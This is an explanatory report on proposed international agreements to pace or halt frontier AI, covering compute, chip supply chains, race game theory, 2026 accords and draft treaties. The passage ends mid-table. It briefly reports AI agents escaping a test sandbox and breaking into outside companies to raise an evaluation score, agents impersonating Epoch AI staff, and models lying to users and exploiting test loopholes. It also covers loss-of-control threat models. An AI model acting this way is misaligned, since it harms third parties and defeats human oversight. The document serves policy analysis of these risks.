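# International agreements to limit AI: the proposals, the rules they need, and how scenarios can test them

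## What problem would an international agreement on AI solve?

An international agreement to limit AI would commit states to slow, cap or halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such agreements since 2023, and the heads of the leading AI companies joined them in 2026. Most of the proposals aim mainly to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) before people know how to keep it under control. ASI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

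Frontier AI needs so much specialised hardware that governments could plausibly limit it. The case for doing so through an international agreement is that the companies and countries that own the hardware each have reasons not to stop on their own.

### How a company builds a frontier model

A frontier model consists largely of its weights, hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A company starts with random weights, feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, and has computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model predicts the data a little better each time. Later stages reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. The whole process is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

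The largest training run with a well-known public estimate, that of Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros), according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The biggest models of 2026 probably took more; the forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* gives a rough guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷. The computing power (compute) used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

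All this arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. Analysts convert different chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* compares the power draw of a single AI chip at full load, around 1,000 watts, to that of a microwave oven. Companies install these chips by the hundred thousand in data centres. The largest known data centre by computing capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, matches 1.5 million H100s. It can draw about 946 megawatts, compared with an average of 800 for the whole city of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

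An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. On these rough assumptions, Colossus 2 could repeat the entire Grok 4 training run in about ten days if it were used for nothing else. But a site of that size takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI can track the construction through satellite images and permit records.

The other ingredient is research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a tenth of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and development. In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Labs use experiments to find better data,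 model designs and training methods. These improvements, known as algorithmic progress, let them reach the same capability with less compute.

Algorithmic progress complicates any rule about hardware, because a training run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year. It may also help companies that are behind, since they can in theory learn from the leaders and skip much of the experimenting. The evidence for this is thin. Epoch AI looked for the pattern in the financial accounts of two Chinese companies and found signs of it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

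### Why the chips come from so few places

At several steps of chip production, only one to three companies can do the work. Nvidia designed the chips that made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. TSMC, a manufacturer based in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips and those that Google, Amazon and AMD design. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to etch the finest features, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Each chip also needs a specialised fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85% of that market and the American firm Micron has the rest, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026). So few companies do this work mostly because it is difficult. The manufacturing works at a scale close to individual atoms, and chip designers would rather pay for TSMC's know-how than try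 to reproduce it.

The US lead in AI chips depends on factories and suppliers in Asia and Europe. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but it is still behind, and US export controls bar it from the best chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chip generations is more than 11 times what Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for the older generation they can make. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

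China has leverage of its own. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, some of which go into chips and data centres. Rhodium Group also expects it to have enough spare electricity by 2030 to power more than twice the data-centre capacity that the United States can.

Most proposals for an agreement start from hardware because chips are physical, expensive and traceable to a handful of factories, whereas a training method can be sent by email. Tracing is far from perfect today. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China has. Production may not stay this concentrated either. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was aiming to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory in 2026, though Rhodium Group calls its ability to deliver unproven.

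### The harms, and who doubts them

The gravest harm is loss of control over ASI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the risk roughly as follows. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but they can't read its goals from its weights or write goals into them. Models are getting better at pursuing long tasks, and some already exploit loopholes in their tests and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to stop them. If a system like that became more capable than humans across the board, it could permanently disempower people, either on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and there would be no chance to try again. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 incident report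 that describes a mild case of models overstepping: during an outside group's safety evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

Nobody can calculate how likely the worst case is, and the estimates given here are personal judgements. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, who favour a treaty, note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that experts disagree about both how likely a loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

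Criminals, terrorists or states could use a capable model, even one well short of superintelligence, for large cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The doubts about this risk concern the evidence. Scholefield and colleagues relay the researcher Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in this respect if it fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but that one that passes may still not help a novice make a weapon. Preventing misuse is also where rival governments most obviously share an interest. After the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, Mark Esposito wrote in a piece featured in the Berkman Klein Center's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) that the United States and China both want to keep dangerous models away from non-state actors.

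Another problem is the race itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns Washington of three risks: it could lose a race to ASI, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or "AI itself wins". The risk of war does not depend on ASI being possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that adversaries become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they merely perceive American AI as a severe enough threat. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, questions the premise of a race, arguing that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. If that is right, a lead of a few months decides little, and a rival has less reason to do anything desperate about it.

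### Why each side waits for the other

A government that took these harms seriously could stop its own companies, but foreign companies could continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Opponents of limits also worry that rivals would gain an advantage. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that Washington should talk to Beijing but accept no enforceable limits, since other countries could use them to catch up or pull ahead. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy asserts that Beijing would sign an agreement intending to cheat, while American law would hold American firms to it.

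In a toy example, countries A and B each choose to hold back or to race for ASI. If both hold back, each scores 6. If either races, the winner scores 10 and the other country 0, as long as the winner keeps control of its ASI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the winner loses control, both countries score −10, even if one of them held back. The two halves of the table assume different risks of losing control. Each cell gives A's average score first, then B's.

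| Risk of losing control | A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A holds back | 6, 6 | −1, 8 |
| 10% | A races | 8, −1 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| 30% | A holds back | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| 30% | A races | 4, −3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

At a 10% risk, A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 against 6) or races (3.5 against −1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 3.5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

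At a risk of 30%, A no longer gains by racing when B holds back. It scores 4 on average by racing and 6 by holding back, so it races only if it expects B to race. This is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable once they exist, so the outcome depends on what each side believes about the other. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is at least 64% sure that B will. The game becomes a trust dilemma at a risk of 20%, where a lone racer's average score falls to 6, the same as under mutual restraint.

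The example also suggests that an agreement could deter cheating even in the harder case, if it made detection likely enough. Suppose B can detect cheating early and responds by racing too. At 10% risk, a cheater then gets 3.5 if caught and 8 if not, so cheating is worse than complying once the chance of detection exceeds about 44%.

Under other assumptions, the two sides have no reason to agree to restraint. Someone who thinks restraint forfeits many benefits might score it at 4 instead of 6 and put the risk at 5%. Two racers then average 4.25 each, so both sides are better off racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from similar payoffs. Two reckless players earn more than two careful ones, in the ratio 68 to 59, so joint caution is better only when the risk of forfeiting the winnings exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. Scholars disagree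 about which game the United States and China are in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for a trust dilemma. The table cannot settle that disagreement, because its key inputs are probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

### Treaties, pledges, moratoriums and pacing

Some of the words for what states might agree on describe how firmly they commit, and others describe what they commit to.

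A treaty is binding under international law, while a government or company can drop a voluntary pledge without breaking any law. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that their nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before the crisis. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Such pledges are easy to get when each side would do what it promises anyway. Neither half of the table describes such a case, although in the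 30% half a pledge that both sides believed might be enough.

A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training run would be 125 times its current size after three years. A pacing rule that allowed a doubling each year would limit it to 8 times its current size, and a moratorium on larger runs would keep it from growing. Capabilities would still slowly increase in all these cases because of algorithmic progress. States could write either kind of limit into a treaty or merely pledge to respect it.

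Both kinds need a line between what is allowed and what is not. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or a number of chips above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same rough assumptions as before, a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

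### The questions an agreement has to answer

Any regime, whatever its legal form, has to answer six questions, and the answers constrain each other. For instance, a lower threshold leaves less room for dangerous work but brings far more computers and people under inspection.

- Who takes part? The United States and China have received about four-fifths of new AI compute since 2022, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host production steps that neither of them can replace quickly.
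- What do the parties limit? They could restrict chips, training runs, research or some combination.
- How does each party find out whether the others are complying? This is verification, and it has to work between governments that do not trust each other.
- What do the parties do about a violation? Enforcement has to deter or stop a covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides from the rest, and could range from sanctions to sabotage.
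- When do the limits end, and who decides that it is safe to lift them?
- What does the agreement cost, and who pays? Scher and colleagues concede that theirs would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse.

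## What have governments and AI companies agreed to so far?

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI system anyone may train. The one treaty on AI deals with other matters. AI companies have made promises, but they can withdraw them. The agreements between the United States and China are mostly agreements to talk.

| Instrument | Date | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
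| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | August 2025 | No obligations on developers | A yearly report and regular meetings |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | Political commitment, in writing | Talks on risks and benefits, and a line for AI incidents |
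| White House accord with six companies | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| US–China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Spoken, known from American officials | Human involvement in military decisions |

### The treaty and the UN bodies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. States outside Europe can join the treaty, and the United States signed it in 2024, but a state is bound only once it ratifies. Parties must ensure that AI systems, above all those that public authorities use, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and report to the other parties on their actions. They must also consider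 a moratorium, but only on particular uses of AI that they themselves judge incompatible with those values.

The convention exempts most of what an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover. It excludes national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely leaves out research on systems not yet in use. A company could train a model of any size without its government breaching the convention. China did not take part in the drafting.

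The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others compare their approaches. Its first two sessions are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can set limits or inspect data centres. The panel could still help a later agreement, since parties that distrust each other's experts might accept its reading of the evidence.

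Two older texts deal more directly with limiting AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they promised little beyond further cooperation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), pledged to define thresholds of unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them.

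The European Union's AI Act binds frontier developers, but it is EU law rather than an international agreement. It imposes extra duties on large training runs but does not cap their size.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic published research reporting that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code added to its codebase. It warned that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing AI development if it kept accelerating, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their successors and each generation builds the next one faster. In an essay the same month, Amodei called for binding domestic rules modelled on those for aviation. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and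 audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. The agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

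The signatories asked only that the US government support international work on the technical methods and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

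Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The list had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The number had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

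The statement is good evidence that senior people at rival companies think they may need to slow down and can't do it alone. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit, because it doesn't specify one. People who want a moratorium soon and people who only want the option of one could both sign it.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowdown should begin, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the July incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

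The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
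2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

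Anthropic committed only to step 1, the one step a company can take alone. Step 1 also makes the other steps checkable, since a company's promise to slow down means little if nobody outside can see its training runs.

Amodei's plan would have China cooperate on AI safety while the United States keeps its advantage in hardware. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, had likewise called in September for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.

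Pacing in this sense is very different from the moratoriums that some campaigners want. Amodei writes that it does not mean halting training, and the November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large and safe development is possible. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. On this view, an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spent the time on alignment, which means making models do what their developers intend.

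Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei in a post on X the same day and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also responded on X, writing "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Amodei promises that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. This makes companies more likely to agree to it, but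 it is also what a market leader would want. The objection is more about who should write and enforce the limits than about whether there should be any.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei's second essay also outlines possible American legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits so that AI systems do not take over their own development entirely. These domestic rules could show other governments that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies, but they would not bind companies in other countries.

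### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", a term the Trump administration uses for AI in general and not only for ASI. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the accord creates no legally binding rules for now. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

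Even so, the accord could help with a later agreement. Amodei considers its measures similar to embedded evaluators, and inspectors checking an international limit would need much the same access as those evaluators. But auditing how carefully a company works does not slow the company down unless somebody can act on a bad result.

### What companies do alone

OpenAI has paused training more than once. Altman said the July breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of a new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, and announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research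 model gained limited internet access.

These episodes show that a leading company can sometimes stop even if its rivals don't, but they are weak evidence about a long slowdown. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest training run grows by only about 5% in 11 days, the length of the September pause. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be at least 30 times as long. OpenAI also decided itself when to stop and resume.

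The July breach also shows the weakness of conditional promises like those made in Seoul. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident may have reached that level. Nolan reported that by late July OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it, but had not confirmed whether the incident was "critical".

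According to Berkowitz, Anthropic has gone back and forth on whether it is worth slowing down alone. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026, but that was to comply with American export controls. The US government also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Both actions limited the use of existing models, but they showed that the government can restrain leading American companies quickly, without a treaty and, as Nolan notes, with few rules.

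### What the United States and China put in writing

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than two weeks later, he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks regularly.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is the Chinese record of the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September. Its seventh item sets up a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange due in November. The two sides also agree to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Amodei's November essay cites the White House fact sheet on the visit as its source for an incident hotline with China.

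These commitments are real but small. The Chinese text, a list of diplomatic outcomes, does not define an incident, set a date for opening the channel, require either side to report anything or place any limit on AI. A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and it was unclear whether the first country's government had ordered the attack.

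The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

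### What officials said afterwards

Both of those come from the American side. Trump said that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). He does not seem to have meant international rules, since he rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

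The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

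The broad version would apply to a drone that selects its own target or a defence system that fires on incoming missiles by itself, while the narrow version would allow both as long as a person had ordered the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contains either version and that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Like the 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, the understanding restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable the AI may become.

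Bessent insisted that the two countries' continuing competition would not affect the understanding. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

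Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff issues as the unfinished business for that meeting.

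## Which treaties and moratoriums have been proposed?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted rules much stricter than anything governments have signed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) was one of the first complete texts. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed it alongside other proposals and proposed their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Later that year, Scher and colleagues published the most fully drafted agreement so far.

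The table compares these three with five others that Scholefield and colleagues describe: the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a certification scheme by Robert Trager and others, a treaty proposed by the campaign group PauseAI, and a framework convention published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches humans at a wide range of intellectual tasks.

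| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Duration | Parties | Body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; AGI and ASI of any size | None | Until an agency has strong evidence that it can build AGI and ASI safely | Any states; two ratifications suffice | An agency that states have yet to negotiate |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Development above a compute threshold outside the consortium | None | Until experts and policymakers are confident of safety | Multinational | The consortium |
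| Bilge, 2023 | Above 10²³ FLOP, only a joint laboratory may develop; above 2.5 × 10²⁵, nobody | None | Unconditional for the top tier | Multilateral | A new international commission |
| Trager and others, 2023 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence | None | Ongoing | States that seek certification | An International AI Organisation |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, above a certain number of weights, or likely to exceed GPT-4 | Results of safety tests | Case by case | United States and China first, then the EU | An international AI safety agency |
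| CIGI, 2024 | Models above set levels of risk | A model crosses a level | Until adequate controls exist | Multilateral | A joint laboratory for the middle level |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Models above a compute threshold still to be set | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | While that finding stands | Must include the United States and China | A network of national institutes |
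| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, chip clusters, some research | None | Unlimited, potentially decades | United States and China first, then as many as possible | A council of those two, with a technical body |

The thresholds are hard to compare directly because crossing 10²⁴ FLOP would mean a ban under one proposal and a licence application under another. Most of them are lower than the thresholds in legislation. The EU imposes extra duties starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so each threshold is partly a guess about how much safety margin to leave.

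Other proposals don't fit the columns as well. The blog Continuations has suggested a cap on the electrical power of new data centres, and in June 2026 the magazine Persuasion published a call for a treaty banning superintelligence. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues for cooperation between the two countries. The second part of the series, Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

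### A global cap, with or without an exception

Miotti calls the text the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, and Scholefield and colleagues also credit Akash Wasil. States would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP, for example by requiring outside audits and good information security. They would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and AGI and ASI regardless of compute. Each state would also report where its large concentrations of AI hardware are and regularly test whether it could stop a training run in an emergency.

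The treaty bans possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as developing them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the draft by Scher and colleagues, GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the treaty, read literally, would have outlawed a product that millions of people were already using. The treaty also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Companies do much of their training with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, and could argue that those operations don't count. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids both problems by leaving existing models in use and counting operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total.

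Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. That makes the treaty easy to bring into force, but the first two states might have no AI industry, and it would bind only them.

If a cap is to last until someone knows how to build AGI safely, someone has to find out how. In the MAGIC proposal, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, an international organisation would develop the most capable systems itself and oversee a moratorium on everyone else. Bilge's treaty has a similar joint laboratory, which would also research alignment, but the treaty sets an upper limit that even the laboratory may not cross.

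CIGI's proposal combines a joint laboratory with limits based on risk instead of FLOP. Only the laboratory could develop models whose risk is above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. CIGI favours a framework convention, a treaty that, like the UN's climate convention, sets out general aims and leaves the specifics to later agreements called protocols. It lists nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, managing its risks and making legitimate decisions about it. States could sign such a convention before agreeing on any threshold, but they would be committed to little until the protocols followed. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who also favour a framework convention, therefore recommend listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating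 them.

People who agree on a cap can still disagree about the joint laboratory. A shared project could attract talented researchers and give its members less reason to race each other. But the cap exists because nobody knows how to build these systems safely, and an international laboratory wouldn't either. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for such a laboratory. Miotti's treaty would have its future agency research highly powerful AI but doesn't specify whether the agency may exceed the cap.

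### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed this treaty in a 2024 Time article. Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025) describes it as a proposal to pause AI when AI safety institutes determine that its risks have become unacceptable. These institutes are government bodies that test AI models, and countries including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan have set them up.

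The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as training methods improved. They would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and its handling of risk. Companies that rent out computing power would have to know who their customers are and report how much compute they use. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to make sure that development paused. Ideally the rules would cover military and government models too.

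A government that doubts the dangers could sign this kind of agreement more easily than a ban, because it would have to pause only if the dangers appeared. But the agreement relies on tests to detect those dangers, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is immature. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and testers can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

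The provisions also don't make it entirely clear who has the burden of proof. Institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but states have to stop development only if the institutes determine that it isn't. For many models, today's tests probably couldn't establish either. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries, though they admit that developers can't yet explain how their models reach conclusions.

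Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay below a set level. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, aims for a new reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

The institutes would also have to trust each other. For security reasons, each may be able to do the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The United States and China would then each depend on the other's institute to call a halt in that country. In early 2025, China had no official national institute, but five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

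### The MIRI draft: a ban and its thresholds

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that ASI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They published their draft agreement, which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, in November 2025 and presented it in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) presents its proposal as a year-by-year story instead.

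Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy ASI, or to allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. Because nobody knows which step would produce ASI, it also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines ASI as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test a system against that definition, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption: any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build ASI. An inspector has to show only that a training run exceeded those limits, whatever the developer intended.

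The limits are in Articles II and IV. The last column below shows how long a run of that size would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored facility.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
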